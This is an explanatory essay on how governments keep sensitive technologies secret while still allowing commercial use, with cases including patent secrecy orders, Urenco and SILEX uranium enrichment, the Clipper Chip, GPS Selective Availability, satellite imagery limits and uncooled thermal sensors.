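The patent office reported 6,471 secrecy orders in force at the end of fiscal 2024, the latest of its counts that the Federation lists. It imposed 356 new orders that year, almost three times as many as the year before. *Your patent sucks*, a video about patents, gives a total of 6,543 for fiscal 2025. The rise of 72 is plausible, but the figure is second-hand.

Most orders cover inventions that the government sponsored (Federation of American Scientists, 2016). The contentious ones are "John Doe" orders, which apply to private inventors with no government backing. These made up 43 of the 85 new orders in fiscal 2018. From 2020 to 2024 the yearly numbers were 21, 29, 1, 25 and 0, and according to the video there were 18 in 2025.

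The zero for 2024 is odd because the Pentagon requested 102 type 3 orders that year, and that type is meant partly for owners without a security agreement. Perhaps all those owners had some other link to the government, or perhaps the office changed how it counts. The published figures are not enough to tell whether either explanation is correct.

The Federation of American Scientists calls John Doe orders "constitutionally suspect" because they stop private people from speaking about their own ideas before any court has considered the matter. The government faced the same objection when it sued *The Progressive* over its article on the hydrogen bomb. The Federation of American Scientists (2013) found no sign that anyone had challenged a John Doe order on free speech grounds, perhaps because inventors, unlike magazines, mostly want to be paid rather than to publish.

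### Who gets to compete

These rules favour established contractors, which already have clearances and can see classified requirements as they appear. The Ohio firm must first persuade an agency or a cleared company to sponsor it, and the cleared companies that understand radar-absorbing coatings best are likely to be its competitors. They may still want it as a supplier. A main contractor that needs the firm for classified work has to start the firm's clearance process, but the firm then enters as a subcontractor rather than a competitor.

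Secrecy orders widen the gap. Suppose Lockheed and the Ohio firm each tried to patent an equally sensitive coating. Lockheed, which has a security agreement, would get a type 2 order and could go on discussing the coating with cleared engineers and customers. The Ohio firm would get a type 3 order and would need a permit to describe the coating to an investor, a possible partner or even a new employee. The difference is sensible, since Lockheed has promised to follow the security rules and has the guards and safes to do so, but it still makes the same discovery worth more to the company that already works for the Pentagon.

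The newcomer may also be unable to find out in advance which technologies are restricted. The patent office screens applications against a list of sensitive technologies that the defence agencies supply. The Federation has posted the 1971 edition of this list and a redacted version from 2009, but the criteria in use when it wrote about the 2018 figures were not public. In 1991 even type 1 orders, which cover unclassified technology, depended on guidelines in a classified list. Officials have some reason for this secrecy, because a detailed list would help a foreign government decide what to look for. But a small firm can therefore spend years developing a product and learn that it is sensitive only when it receives a secrecy order.

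## How has classified uranium enrichment been run as a business?

Enrichment raises the proportion of uranium-235, the form that splits most readily, from about 0.7% in natural uranium to the 3–5% that most power reactors need. An operator can adapt the same plant to enrich uranium much further, to the level a bomb requires.

Governments classify the best enrichment methods, but power stations still have to buy fuel. For about half a century, the United States owned its enrichment plants and hired private contractors to run them. Three European governments instead set up a company that sells enrichment to customers who never see the machines. An Australian firm hopes to do something similar in Kentucky with lasers.

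### The centrifuge becomes a secret

The American plants used gaseous diffusion, which needs huge buildings and a great deal of electricity. A gas centrifuge does the same job by spinning a uranium gas so fast that the heavier and lighter molecules begin to separate. The Manhattan Project tried centrifuges but gave up on them, partly because the trial machines kept breaking down. Scientists taken prisoner by the Soviet Union had more success after the war. One of them, Gernot Zippe, later returned to Germany and then took what he had learned to an unclassified project at the University of Virginia.

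By the late 1950s, the centrifuge was not much of a secret. German universities and companies worked on it openly, and Brazil had obtained three small German machines a few years after American officials blocked the sale. In *The Gas Centrifuge Secret*, Burr (2015) uses declassified documents to trace how the United States and its allies then tried to hide the technology.

In February 1960 the Atomic Energy Commission told other agencies that about twenty countries could build a centrifuge plant able to enrich enough uranium for about ten bombs a year. Union Carbide, one of its contractors, concluded that a small hidden plant would not be very difficult to build. But the United States could not classify the technology alone, because the Germans were thought to have the most extensive programme in the world. West German law barred the government from classifying its centrifuge work if the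 British or Dutch left theirs open. German officials also worried that secret nuclear research would look like a weapons programme, which their treaties forbade. American diplomats expected German companies to ask for compensation.

American industry was not keen on secrecy either. John McCone, the commission's chairman, reported that General Electric and Dow Chemical wanted to develop the centrifuge as unclassified work. He told Congress that controlling the secret might be "almost entirely impossible" but that it was "worth trying".

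An American team visited Bonn, The Hague and London in July 1960 and was somewhat surprised to find the Germans willing to classify their enrichment work. Within weeks somebody leaked the confidential talks to *Nucleonics Week*, a trade publication. A furious German diplomat said that if this was what Americans called classification, his government "might be better off without it". In October the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* ran the story on their front pages, and one of them described a cheaper way to make an atomic bomb. The German foreign ministry then confirmed at a press conference that it was classifying the work and blamed the Americans for suggesting it. The Dutch classified their work in early 1961, and the British had already done so.

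The centrifuge's history nearly reverses the three-stage sequence of rumour, acknowledgement and restricted production. The technology was public before it was secret, and governments acknowledged the secrecy almost as soon as they imposed it. The negotiations also drew attention to what they were meant to hide, because readers around the world learned from the press coverage that the centrifuge might be a route to a bomb.

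The four governments could realistically protect only future improvements. British officials pointed out that someone might already be able to make bomb material from published research, though inefficiently. Jacob Kistemaker, who led the Dutch research, thought the unreleased practical know-how might be the key. American figures released later suggest that there was still plenty to protect. According to *Declassification Proceeds Methodically at Energy Department* (Aftergood, 2012), the enriching capacity of a centrifuge rose about 77-fold between 1961 and 1967, from 0.39 to 30 of the industry's standard units a year. The Energy Department declassified those numbers only in 2008, partly because an outside researcher, Scott Kemp, had been studying the subject independently. Still, an Atomic Energy Commission task force admitted in about January 1967 that a country might make "significant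 progress" from unclassified information alone.

Burr gives two counts of the Americans who had held clearances for centrifuge information by late 1966, 495 and 600, compared with 20,000 for gaseous diffusion and around half a million for nuclear weapons. After the four private centrifuge projects stopped at the commission's request, the government continued alone. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Facility Licensing*, the government installed or ran some 2,000 machines in Tennessee and Ohio in the 1980s. In 1986 it shut the project down in favour of a laser process that never reached production either.

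### Urenco sells the service and keeps the machine

Wilhelm Groth, a leading German centrifuge scientist, warned American officials in 1960 that state secrecy would discourage research and investment. He preferred what he called industrial secrecy, in which companies guard their own methods. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany combined the two. On 4 March 1970 they signed a treaty in the Dutch town of Almelo to develop the centrifuge together, and they created a company, Urenco, to exploit it commercially.

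A committee of the British, Dutch and German governments supervises Urenco, and all three must agree before its technology goes to another country. Their treaty also set common rules for classifying centrifuge information, so Germany no longer had to worry that a neighbour might leave the same work unclassified. The British and Dutch governments now each own a third of Urenco, and two German power companies share the rest.

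An electricity company that wants fuel sends Urenco ordinary uranium as a chemical compound, pays for a stated amount of enrichment and gets enriched uranium back. It can negotiate the price, test the product and compare Urenco with competitors without learning anything about centrifuge design. Urenco can therefore publish the location and capacity of its plants while the machines inside remain classified. This arrangement suits enrichment unusually well because one batch of enriched uranium is much like another and reveals little about how it was made.

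The Almelo arrangement also shared the technology much less widely than the American access permits of the 1950s did. The governments gave the secret only to Urenco and let everyone else buy the enriched uranium. The arrangement worked commercially, and Urenco owns the first commercial centrifuge plant in the United States, which opened in New Mexico in 2010.

Secrecy caused a problem for international inspectors, who have to make sure that a civilian plant is not producing bomb material. The obvious way to check is to walk among the machines, but this can also teach inspectors about the classified technology. In the early 1980s the countries with centrifuge technology and the inspectorates agreed, as a compromise, that inspectors may enter the machine halls at short notice but only a limited number of times a year.

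### Running a machine that one may not open

When a customer wants a whole plant rather than enriched uranium, the supplier can deliver the centrifuges as a "black box". The supplier's staff install the sealed machines. The operator feeds uranium in, collects the product and watches the instruments, but may not open the machines or see the drawings.

In 2006 the French company Areva, which needed to replace an ageing diffusion plant, bought half of Enrichment Technology Company, the Urenco subsidiary that makes the centrifuges. France had first signed a treaty with the three Almelo governments. Although Areva owned half of the manufacturer, it ran the centrifuges at its own plant as black boxes, without access to their design. This arrangement protected a valuable commercial design and limited the number of people who knew it. It can hardly have been meant to keep France from making a bomb,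 since France had possessed nuclear weapons since 1960.

A black box hides how the enrichment technology works but does not control what the plant produces, so a black-box plant needs inspectors as much as any other. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Proliferation Assessment in Licensing Process for Enrichment or Reprocessing Facilities* (2013) treats the black box as a supplement to the Commission's security rules, not a replacement for them.

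The supplier also depends on the operator's promise not to look inside. If a government seized a plant and took the machines apart, secrecy would depend on how hard they are to copy. In 1960, the commission's director of classification assured Congress that Brazil did not know how to make the centrifuges it had bought. Senator Albert Gore Sr. asked whether Brazil was really incapable of reproducing something it owned, and the director said it was, because the machines were not easy to produce. That was probably true at the time, but Brazil's industry could have become able to copy them within a few years.

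### Khan and the subcontractor

The worst failure of restricted production in this industry came through a contractor's employee, not a customer. In 1972 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took a job in Amsterdam with FDO, an engineering laboratory that did contract work for Urenco's Dutch partner. In late 1974 he spent about two weeks at Almelo helping to translate German documents on an advanced centrifuge into Dutch. India had tested a nuclear device that May, and Khan had already offered to help Pakistan's prime minister. At the end of 1975 he returned to Pakistan with centrifuge designs and knowledge of which European companies made the parts.

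Compartmentalisation is weak protection against somebody in Khan's position, because a translator has to read the whole document. A joint business in three countries needs translators, subcontractors and component makers, whereas the American programme had limited its secrets to a few hundred cleared people, partly because it was not run as a business. A Dutch court convicted Khan in his absence in 1983 of trying to obtain classified information, but another court overturned the verdict in 1985 because the authorities had not served the summons properly.

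Pakistan needed more than the drawings to build a bomb. Burr stresses that Khan's organisation had to build secret purchasing networks to get dual-use equipment, and Pakistan also had other sources of information. Kistemaker had been right in 1960 that know-how needed guarding, but some of it was for sale. The list of suppliers may have been as useful as the designs, since a buyer who knows which workshop makes a difficult part does not have to learn to make it.

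Khan's organisation later passed equipment and designs to Iran, and the technology also reached North Korea. Burr reports the view that this gave Iran a head start, but Kemp argues that Iran might have done better with the simpler type of machine that Zippe had worked on. If Kemp is right, stolen secrets can lead a thief to attempt something too difficult, and the simpler designs that governments had failed to classify in time were more dangerous than the stolen ones.

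### An Australian invention becomes an American secret

Urenco began with technology that governments already controlled, whereas the laser process known as SILEX began in a private company. Laser enrichment uses light of a precisely chosen wavelength to excite molecules containing one isotope of uranium but not the others, so that the two groups can be separated. According to the Department of Energy's *Record of Decision To Classify Certain Elements of the SILEX Process* (2001), Silex Systems of Australia had been developing its version since 1992. In 1996 USEC, the company that was taking over the US government's enrichment plants, bought the rights to evaluate and further develop it.

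USEC had also inherited the government's laser process, which had displaced the centrifuge in 1986. In June 1999, less than a year after USEC became fully private, its board voted to suspend that process. Laser Focus World's *US Enrichment Corp. shuts down AVLIS* (1999) reports that USEC preferred another laser technology, which it thought simpler and cheaper to put into use. USEC thus gave up a process the government had spent years developing and turned to one invented abroad.

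The two governments first had to agree on how to protect the technology, so they negotiated a treaty-like agreement that allowed them to share Restricted Data on it. The State Department assessed the risk that the agreement might help nuclear weapons spread. President Clinton wrote to Congress about the agreement in 1999, and Silex Systems' *SILEX Uranium Enrichment Technology* dates it to May 2000. According to the company, both governments formally classified the technology in June 2001. The US energy secretary declared certain elements of it Restricted Data, without saying publicly which ones. Silex had been working on the process for nine years by then.

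Nobody contested the decision to classify the process. *DOE Classifies Privately Held Info* (2001), in the Federation of American Scientists newsletter Secrecy News, reported that an Energy Department official called the procedure "non-adversarial" and said the owners would not contest it. The owners had good reasons to cooperate, since they wanted to build a plant in the United States, which they could not do against the government's wishes, and classification would make it harder for competitors to learn how the process worked. Unlike Howard Morland, the journalist whose hydrogen bomb article the government tried to stop, Silex did not need to publish what it knew, because it wanted to sell what its process could make.

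### Silex was not the only case

The American government has classified privately generated information in cases other than Silex, though people sometimes describe Silex as the only one. Secrecy News once made this claim, then corrected it after hearing from Andrew Weston-Dawkes, who directed the Energy Department's classification office. He could remember at least one other case offhand, which involved a technology similar to the government's own laser enrichment process. Bryan Siebert, a former director of the same office, recalled that the government had also treated some of a private company's laser fusion work as classified in the early 1970s.

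The public notice does set Silex apart, and the 1998 rule on such decisions also requires it. Before then, the government had no duty to announce such decisions, so outsiders cannot count the earlier cases. Both former and serving officials seem to have been speaking from memory.

The classification office also seeks out private-sector work that might need review. Weston-Dawkes spoke of "a long history of us going out to people". In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission published a notice telling anyone who had demonstrated a new way of separating isotopes to report it, so that the commission could give advice on classification. The Atomic Energy Act requires anyone in the United States who invents something useful for producing bomb or reactor material to report it to the Energy Department, unless they have applied for a patent. The secrecy-order system will normally catch such inventions when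 a patent application is filed.

### The case against a licence

In 2006 Silex licensed the uranium process exclusively to Global Laser Enrichment (GLE), later majority-owned by General Electric and Hitachi. GLE built a test facility in Wilmington, North Carolina, and applied in June 2009 to build a commercial plant there. Objections grew as the plan progressed.

Slakey and Cohen, a physicist and an economist, argued in *Nature* in 2010 that enrichment was becoming so cheap and compact that satellites could hardly detect it, and that the risks outweighed the benefits. In UC Irvine's *Laser-based uranium enrichment risky*, Cohen said a smaller, cheaper technology would be "easier to steal and easier to hide". They had a point about the benefits. Enrichment accounts for about 5% of the cost of nuclear electricity by Silex's own figures, so even halving the price of enrichment would cut an electricity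 bill by 2.5% at most.

That November Slakey petitioned the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on behalf of the American Physical Society, the main association of American physicists, to require every applicant for an enrichment licence to assess whether its plant might help nuclear weapons spread. The society argued that the existing rules covered guards, locks, accounting and clearances separately, and that nobody had to consider these together and ask whether the technology itself was a good idea. The commission received comments from 2,389 people, most of whom sent an identical email in support. Only two letters opposed the petition.

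The commission issued GLE's licence on 25 September 2012, while the petition was still under review, and rejected the petition the following year. In its published reply, the commission made several arguments, some better than others.

The most persuasive objection was that a company is the wrong body to judge the intentions of foreign governments, because it has no access to intelligence. That is a reason for the government to do the assessment instead. The State Department had assessed SILEX before the technology came to the United States, but by 2012 that assessment was more than a decade old, and it dealt with moving the technology from Australia. GLE had commissioned an assessment for its own purposes, but did not submit it, and the commission did not consider it. In *Is America About to Launch a New Wave of Nuclear Proliferation?*, published in The National Interest, James Acton of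 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace complained that nobody in government was doing a thorough assessment. He did not necessarily oppose the technology, but thought it "crazy" to commercialise it first and analyse it later.

The commission also denied that a laser plant would be hard to find. GLE's plant would occupy nearly 100 acres, with a main building of about 600,000 square feet. It would be only a third to a half smaller than a centrifuge plant and would use about as much energy. These figures are fair evidence against claims that laser enrichment would make a commercial plant too small to notice, but the main worry is a secret plant built for weapons. Supplying a bomb or two a year would take only a tiny fraction of a commercial plant's capacity, and nobody would build such a plant to compete on price. One commenter had pointed out that even an inefficient pilot plant could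 be dangerous.

The commission expected laser plants to give off environmental traces that would identify them. A GLE official had also said in August 2010 that SILEX plants would have detectable signatures, but did not say what they were, and The National Interest noted that secrecy made the claim difficult to verify. The commission and the company may well have been right, but outsiders could not check because the government had classified the evidence they needed.

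The society's last objection was that commercial success might attract countries that wanted a bomb. Several advocacy groups wrote, in a letter published by POGO, that the government's 1999 assessment had acknowledged this danger. The commission answered that whether a licence might demonstrate that a technology works "is not a consideration" in its process. The commission may be reading its legal duties correctly, but a successful laser plant would show every government that the method works, as the bombing of Hiroshima did for the atomic bomb, even if the plant's designs stayed secret.

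The added danger from commercial laser enrichment depends on what else a would-be bomb-maker could do. Iraq and South Korea both experimented secretly with laser enrichment before any company had made it profitable, so a commercial failure would not remove the temptation. Centrifuges are proven and have already spread. Silex's history also suggests that the laser process is difficult, since the company began in 1992 and, even with help from some of the world's most experienced nuclear firms, took until 2025 to complete a large-scale demonstration. The added danger is probably real but smaller than the society's experts implied when they used the phrase "game changer". The regulators accepted part of the criticism. *Staff Requirements* (Bavol, 2013) records that in May 2013 the commissioners told their staff to keep reviewing whether the rules were strong enough for enrichment technologies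 that they had not licensed before.

### From North Carolina to Kentucky

GLE had a classified process, an exclusive right to use it and a federal licence, but no sufficiently profitable use for them, and it never built the North Carolina plant. General Electric and Hitachi announced in April 2016 that they wanted to leave the venture, citing changed priorities and a poor market. By December 2020, GLE was winding down its operations, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Global Laser Enrichment Facility Licensing*.

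The venture recovered under new owners. Silex now holds 51% of GLE and the Canadian uranium company Cameco holds 49%. In October 2025 the technology passed level 6 on the Energy Department's readiness scale, which roughly means a working pilot-scale system under realistic conditions. GLE has moved its commercial plans to Paducah, Kentucky, where a government diffusion plant closed in 2013 and left behind a vast stock of depleted uranium that still contains some uranium-235. GLE agreed in 2016 to buy a large part of the stock. It plans to re-enrich this material to the natural level and also to make reactor fuel.

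On 30 November 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed GLE to build and operate the Paducah plant, after a 16-month review. World Nuclear News' *NRC issues licence for world's first commercial laser enrichment plant* (2026) and the commission's own announcement both describe the plant as the first of its kind. It would be the first if GLE builds it, although the commission licensed another in 2012. The licence allows up to 6 million units of enrichment a year, and Silex says the plant could make fuel containing up to 8% uranium-235. Bomb material is far richer, and the commission's inspectors are supposed to make sure that no plant exceeds its limit.

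The Energy Department classified the process, owns the depleted uranium that GLE wants to buy, and is helping to pay for the technology's development. The government has an interest in the plant's success because American power companies still buy Russian enrichment, and the waivers that permit this end on 1 January 2028. Mercer (2026), in *NRC Licenses First New Laser Uranium Enrichment Plant in Nearly 15 Years*, calculates that the plant's full licensed output would equal 47% of what American reactor operators bought in 2025. But the project will cost about $1.76 billion, GLE aims to start production only in 2030, and its owners have not yet made a final decision to invest.

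## How do civilian products reach the market while the full capability is withheld?

Urenco can sell enriched uranium without revealing how its centrifuges work because the centrifuges stay in the plant. Few products can be separated from their technology this way. A telephone scrambler must contain a cipher and a thermal camera must contain a sensor, so the buyer gets the technology along with the product. Governments have still let civilians buy such products while withholding some of the capability. They can seal the secret part so that the buyer cannot get at it, sell a version that works less well than the military's, or release the technology to only a few firms.

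### A cipher sealed in a chip

In 1992 AT&T announced the TSD 3600, a one-pound box that fitted between a telephone and its handset and encrypted calls at the push of a button. It cost $1,295 and used the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a public cipher. *Privacy on the Line* (Diffie and Landau, 2007) calls it the first attempt to sell modern secure telephones to a mass market. An AT&T manager with good connections in the intelligence world discussed the product with the NSA, which worried that police would no longer be able to understand the calls they tapped.

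The NSA proposed a different cipher that left a way in for the police, and AT&T agreed to use it in some models. FBI director Sessions (1993) told the White House in February 1993 that the NSA had developed the scheme at the Justice Department's request. The government would buy 9,000 of the modified devices at about $1,000 each. AT&T later recalled the DES models.

The White House announced the "Clipper Chip" on 16 April 1993 in its *Statement by the Press Secretary*. Almost no rumour had preceded it. AT&T had told prospective customers to expect a new federal encryption standard, but Blaze, then a young researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011) that most civilian cryptographers learned of the scheme from the *New York Times*. This counts against the idea that rumour comes before acknowledgement, since the government revealed the programme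 and offered the product at the same time.

The chip held a cipher called Skipjack, which the NSA had classified Secret. Two telephones first agreed on a new key for the call. Each chip then sent a short block of data called the law enforcement access field. The block contained the chip's serial number and the call's key, which the chip had encrypted with a second key unique to itself. The receiving chip would not decrypt anything until it had a valid block. Police with a court order could record the call, read the serial number and ask two government agencies for the chip's unique key. Each agency held one half, which was useless without the other.

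The manufacturer made the chip tamper-resistant so that nobody could read the Skipjack cipher out of it. Five outside experts whom the government had invited to examine Skipjack explained in *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report* (Brickell, Denning and colleagues, 1993) why it had to stay secret. They wrote that anyone who knew the cipher could build a device that worked with official ones but left out the field that gave the government access. Publication would also reveal how the NSA designed ciphers, but it would not make customers' encrypted calls any easier to break.

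Customers and manufacturers had little say in this. One company, Mykotronx of Torrance, California, programmed and sold the chips, and the government reserved the right to decide which firms could put them in their products. Diffie and Landau point out that this was odd for a federal standard, which normally specifies how any company can build a conforming product. Days before NIST, the standards agency, adopted the scheme in February 1994, the NSA tried to widen it from telephone communications to telecommunications systems in general. NIST's scientists objected, and the change was dropped.

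### What the experts checked, and what they left for later

Buyers could not inspect Skipjack, so NIST invited eleven experts to review it and reassure them. Five accepted. The reviewers compared Skipjack's 80-bit keys with the 56-bit keys of DES. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so 24 extra bits multiply it by about 17 million. If the cost of computing halves every 18 months, that advantage disappears after 24 × 1.5 = 36 years, so trying every Skipjack key in 2029 would cost as much as trying every DES key did in 1993. The reviewers also found no shortcut that would make trying every key unnecessary.

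The panel met for two three-day sessions and did some work in between. Its members admitted they could not repeat an evaluation on the NSA's scale, and mostly reviewed how the agency had done its own. One of the five, David Maher of AT&T, had come up with the design behind the TSD 3600. These facts gave sceptics a reason to discount the panel's verdict on the cipher, though they did not make it wrong. The reviewers also left their assessment of the wider system, including the access field, to a later report.

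The NSA lent Blaze samples of a computer card containing a related chip and agreed to let him publish what he learned. In 1994 he showed that the chips checked the access field too loosely. A determined user could encrypt with Skipjack while sending a field that looked valid but was useless to the police. The cipher's design went back to 1987 and dozens of NSA analysts had attacked it, whereas Blaze believes the agency drew up the escrow scheme in a hurry after hearing of AT&T's plans, which may explain why only the cipher held up.

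In its *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* of 2 June 1994, NIST replied that Blaze's technique did not affect users' privacy and took 28 minutes, far too long for setting up a telephone call. Government researchers had known that someone could defeat the access feature with enough effort, and had accepted this. NIST added that anyone who wanted to avoid wiretaps would use another encryption device. This was true, but it was also one of the main objections to Clipper, because the people police most wanted to wiretap had the most reason not to buy it.

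NIST had received 320 letters during the public consultation, nearly all of them hostile, and the devices sold poorly. By the autumn of 1995 AT&T had sold about 17,000 devices of all models, 9,000 of them to the FBI. No other company produced a full product with the chip. Blaze writes in the caption to the photograph *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)* that most of the government's units sat unopened in storage for more than ten years.

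Diffie and Landau think the original DES model might have sold well and that Clipper killed it. This is hard to judge, because few people had paid over a thousand dollars to scramble their calls. Blaze emphasizes cost more. Encryption was moving into software, which costs almost nothing to copy, while Clipper required a special chip. Blaze doubts the scheme would have succeeded even without the flaw he found.

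The same shift to software ended Skipjack's secrecy. The Department of Defense's *Encryption Formulas Declassified* (1998) announced on 23 June that the NSA had released the cipher so that companies could make software and smartcards compatible with Fortezza, the military's encryption card. *The 1998 Crypto Year-in-Review* (Schneier, 1998) explained that the NSA wanted Fortezza in software and could get it only by declassifying the cipher. Anyone can take a program apart, so software could not keep the cipher secret. Its design had stayed secret for just over five years after the public first heard of Skipjack.

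Outside cryptographers began analysing Skipjack at once. The cipher scrambles a message in 32 rounds, and by August an Israeli group had a new kind of attack that worked against a 31-round version but not the full cipher. Schneier thought that either the NSA had not known of the technique or it had known exactly how many rounds it needed. The five invited experts could hardly have settled this, because academics had not yet described the method.

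The government later stopped treating secrecy as necessary for a strong cipher. In 2003 it approved the Advanced Encryption Standard for information up to Top Secret. Two Belgians had designed the cipher, and an open competition had selected it. Classified material still requires approved equipment, so officials now control the device and its keys while leaving the cipher public.

### A signal made worse on purpose

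A government can sell a weaker version of a technology or, as with the Global Positioning System (GPS), give it away. Each GPS satellite broadcasts the time and its own position. A receiver measures how long the signals from several satellites took to arrive, converts the delays into distances and calculates its position from them. Radio waves travel about 300 metres in a millionth of a second, so a clock error of a third of a millionth of a second changes the measured distance by about 100 metres.

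The Pentagon deliberately made civilian GPS less accurate. From 25 March 1990, according to the government briefing *GPS SA Event Talking Points*, it varied the satellites' clock signals and altered the orbital data they broadcast, a practice called Selective Availability. Civilian receivers were then accurate only to within about 100 metres horizontally 95% of the time. Military receivers could remove the errors, which followed a coded pattern. The military also had its own signal, encrypted with a classified code, which an enemy could neither use nor easily imitate.

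Clipper required officials to approve each manufacturer, but anyone could build or buy a GPS receiver and use it for any purpose. The Pentagon only had to decide how precise the public signal would be, and it gave hikers, shipping lines and foreign armies the same accuracy of 100 metres.

This simplicity had a drawback, because the satellites could not degrade the signal for one region alone. The degradation affected American civilians, soldiers and allies as well as potential enemies. The armed forces had too few military receivers when Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, and many troops carried commercial ones that they had bought or their families had sent. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GPS in Peace and War* recounts that the Pentagon turned off the degradation so that these would work properly. The National Research Council's *The Global Positioning System* (1995) attributes more than one such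 relaxation to the shortage of military receivers.

Civilians also learned to cancel the error. A station at a precisely known location can compare its true position with the one GPS gives, then broadcast corrections to nearby receivers, which have almost the same error. The US Coast Guard ran a network of these stations that gave ships positions accurate to one to three metres, while another part of the government was degrading the signal. An enemy could have done the same wherever it could set up a station, although this would have been harder over a distant battlefield.

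The council, which belongs to the National Academies, recommended in 1995 that the Pentagon immediately set the degradation of the GPS signal to zero. Lopez, writing in *Flight International*, quoted a warning from the council's joint study with another body that the practice "sustains foreign doubts" about American promises to keep GPS available. Foreign governments had some reason to hesitate before landing aircraft with a signal that the Pentagon could degrade at any time.

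The White House's *U.S. Global Positioning System Policy* (1996) set yearly presidential reviews of the deliberate degradation of civilian GPS signals, starting in 2000, and President Clinton committed to ending the practice by 2006. He ended it at the first review. In his *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals*, Clinton (2000) promised civilians up to ten times better accuracy from midnight on 1 May. The defence secretary had recommended the change, and Clinton cited threat assessments that found it would do little harm to national security. The military had also shown that it could deny GPS to an enemy in one region, so it no longer needed to degrade the signal everywhere.

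The limit had lasted ten years, with interruptions, and the government did not bring it back after the terrorist attacks on New York and Washington, when it had an obvious excuse. On 17 September 2001, six days after the attacks, officials announced that the policy had not changed, in a notice reproduced on the government's website under *Selective Availability*. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2007) went further and announced that future satellites would lack the ability to degrade the civilian signal, which is a stronger assurance than a promise not to use that ability.

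The commercial value of civilian GPS made it harder to defend deliberately degrading the civilian signal. The White House's *Improving the Civilian Global Positioning System (GPS)* (2000) reported more than four million users and projected that the market would double from $8 billion in three years. Weeden (2025) cites a 2019 estimate that GPS has brought the United States over $1.4 trillion in economic benefits, though that figure covers the whole system and does not measure what the degradation cost. The United States stopped the deliberate degradation in 2000, but the encrypted military signal remains off limits to ordinary civilians and still resists interference better than the open one.

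American encryption software went through a similar change at almost the same time. Under a 1992 deal, companies could quickly get permission to export products with keys of up to 40 bits, which a personal computer could break in about a month. Diffie and Landau (2000) argue in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* that the export limit also weakened security at home. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad and did not want to pay for two versions or show foreign customers that theirs was inferior. The government substantially relaxed the rules in January 2000.

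### Pictures with the detail held back

Satellite photography fits the sequence of rumour, acknowledgement and restricted production better than Clipper or GPS does. Officials acknowledged the existence of reconnaissance satellites in 1978 and of the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs them, in September 1992. The following month Congress passed the Land Remote Sensing Policy Act, which made it easier for private companies to get a licence to photograph the Earth from space. The Commerce Department issues the licences after consulting the defence and foreign policy agencies.

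A French company had been selling satellite images in which each pixel covered ten metres of ground since 1986, and Russia began offering images with two-metre detail in 1992. In March 1994 the Clinton administration decided to let American firms sell images as sharp as one metre. Ikonos, the first satellite to provide them, reached orbit in September 1999. Images comparable to those from spy satellites therefore went on sale 21 years after the government admitted that such satellites existed, though building and launching Ikonos took several of those years.

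Among other restrictions, the licences for years barred companies from selling ordinary customers images sharper than half a metre. GeoEye-1, a commercial satellite launched in 2008, could record details of 41 centimetres, but its owner had to reduce its pictures to 50 centimetres for everyone except the US government and approved customers. In 2014 the Commerce Department lowered the limit to 25 centimetres. Halving a pixel's width quarters the area it covers, so a picture at the new limit could show the same car with four times as many pixels.

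The government could also order a company to stop photographing an area, or to withhold the pictures, when national security or foreign policy required it. This power, known as shutter control, alarmed news organisations, but the government had never formally used it by 2020. When the United States went to war in Afghanistan in 2001, the Pentagon instead bought exclusive rights to Ikonos images of the country. The company welcomed the business, and paying was quicker than giving an order that the press might challenge in court.

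A 1996 law gave Israel special protection by barring American companies from selling images of the country more detailed than those available from other commercial sources. Regulators set the limit at two metres and left it there until 2020, when they reduced it to 40 centimetres. For several years before the change, customers could buy French satellite images at around half a metre, while the rule stopped American firms from selling images that detailed.

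The Commerce Department rewrote its general rules in 2020 to deal with this problem. A satellite that produces much the same pictures as foreign competitors' satellites now faces very few operating restrictions. If its capabilities are new to the market, officials can impose temporary conditions, normally for no more than three years. How long these conditions last depends largely on when foreign companies match those capabilities. In 2023 the department removed 39 such conditions from existing licences.

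### Released to a handful of firms

Thermal cameras form pictures from the infrared radiation that warm objects give off. Until the 1990s, the good ones needed liquid nitrogen or a small refrigerator to cool their detectors. The American company Honeywell developed the microbolometer, a sensor that works without cooling. Knowmade's *Honeywell Microbolometer Patent Portfolio Analysis* (2015) traces the work to the late 1970s. A Defense Department contract kept the work classified until 1992.

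Each pixel in the sensor is a thin film of vanadium oxide on a tiny platform, which two long, narrow legs hold above a silicon chip. Infrared radiation warms the film and changes its electrical resistance, and the chip measures the change. The legs are narrow so that little heat escapes through them. *Uncooled infrared arrays sense image scenes* (Kreider, Howard and colleagues, 1997) gives figures for a version that Boeing made. An extra billionth of a watt of radiation warms a pixel by roughly 0.008 °C, which changes its resistance by about 0.02%. The chip has to detect changes this small in 76,800 pixels, thirty times a second.

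The sensor could distinguish temperatures about 0.1 °C apart, compared with 0.025 °C for the best cooled detectors. But it used only about a watt of power, withstood violent shocks and could be made with little more than ordinary chip-making equipment. Fire brigades could now consider buying a camera, although missile designers might still prefer cooled detectors.

Secrecy distorted the public record of the invention. Honeywell published only two groups of related patents on it before 1992. Kreider and colleagues dated the sensor's development to the early 1990s, around the time outsiders could first read about it, even though they worked for Boeing, which made the sensor under licence. Honeywell applied for one of its main patents in 1986 and received it only in 1994. American patents at the time ran for 17 years from grant, so the wait probably postponed Honeywell's monopoly without shortening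 it. The company may even have gained from the delay, since there was hardly any civilian market in 1986.

After declassification Honeywell licensed the sensor to several firms, and the ones that made it in quantity were defence contractors. They were a natural choice because they already knew infrared technology and had the factories and military customers. Flight International reported that Rockwell's licence included the transfer of the technology for production. The magazine listed missile seekers and night vision among the military uses, but the partners planned to demonstrate the sensor in commercial systems made by another company, Inframetrics. Rockwell's infrared unit later passed to Boeing, which in 1997 was the only licensee that sold the bare sensor to other camera makers.

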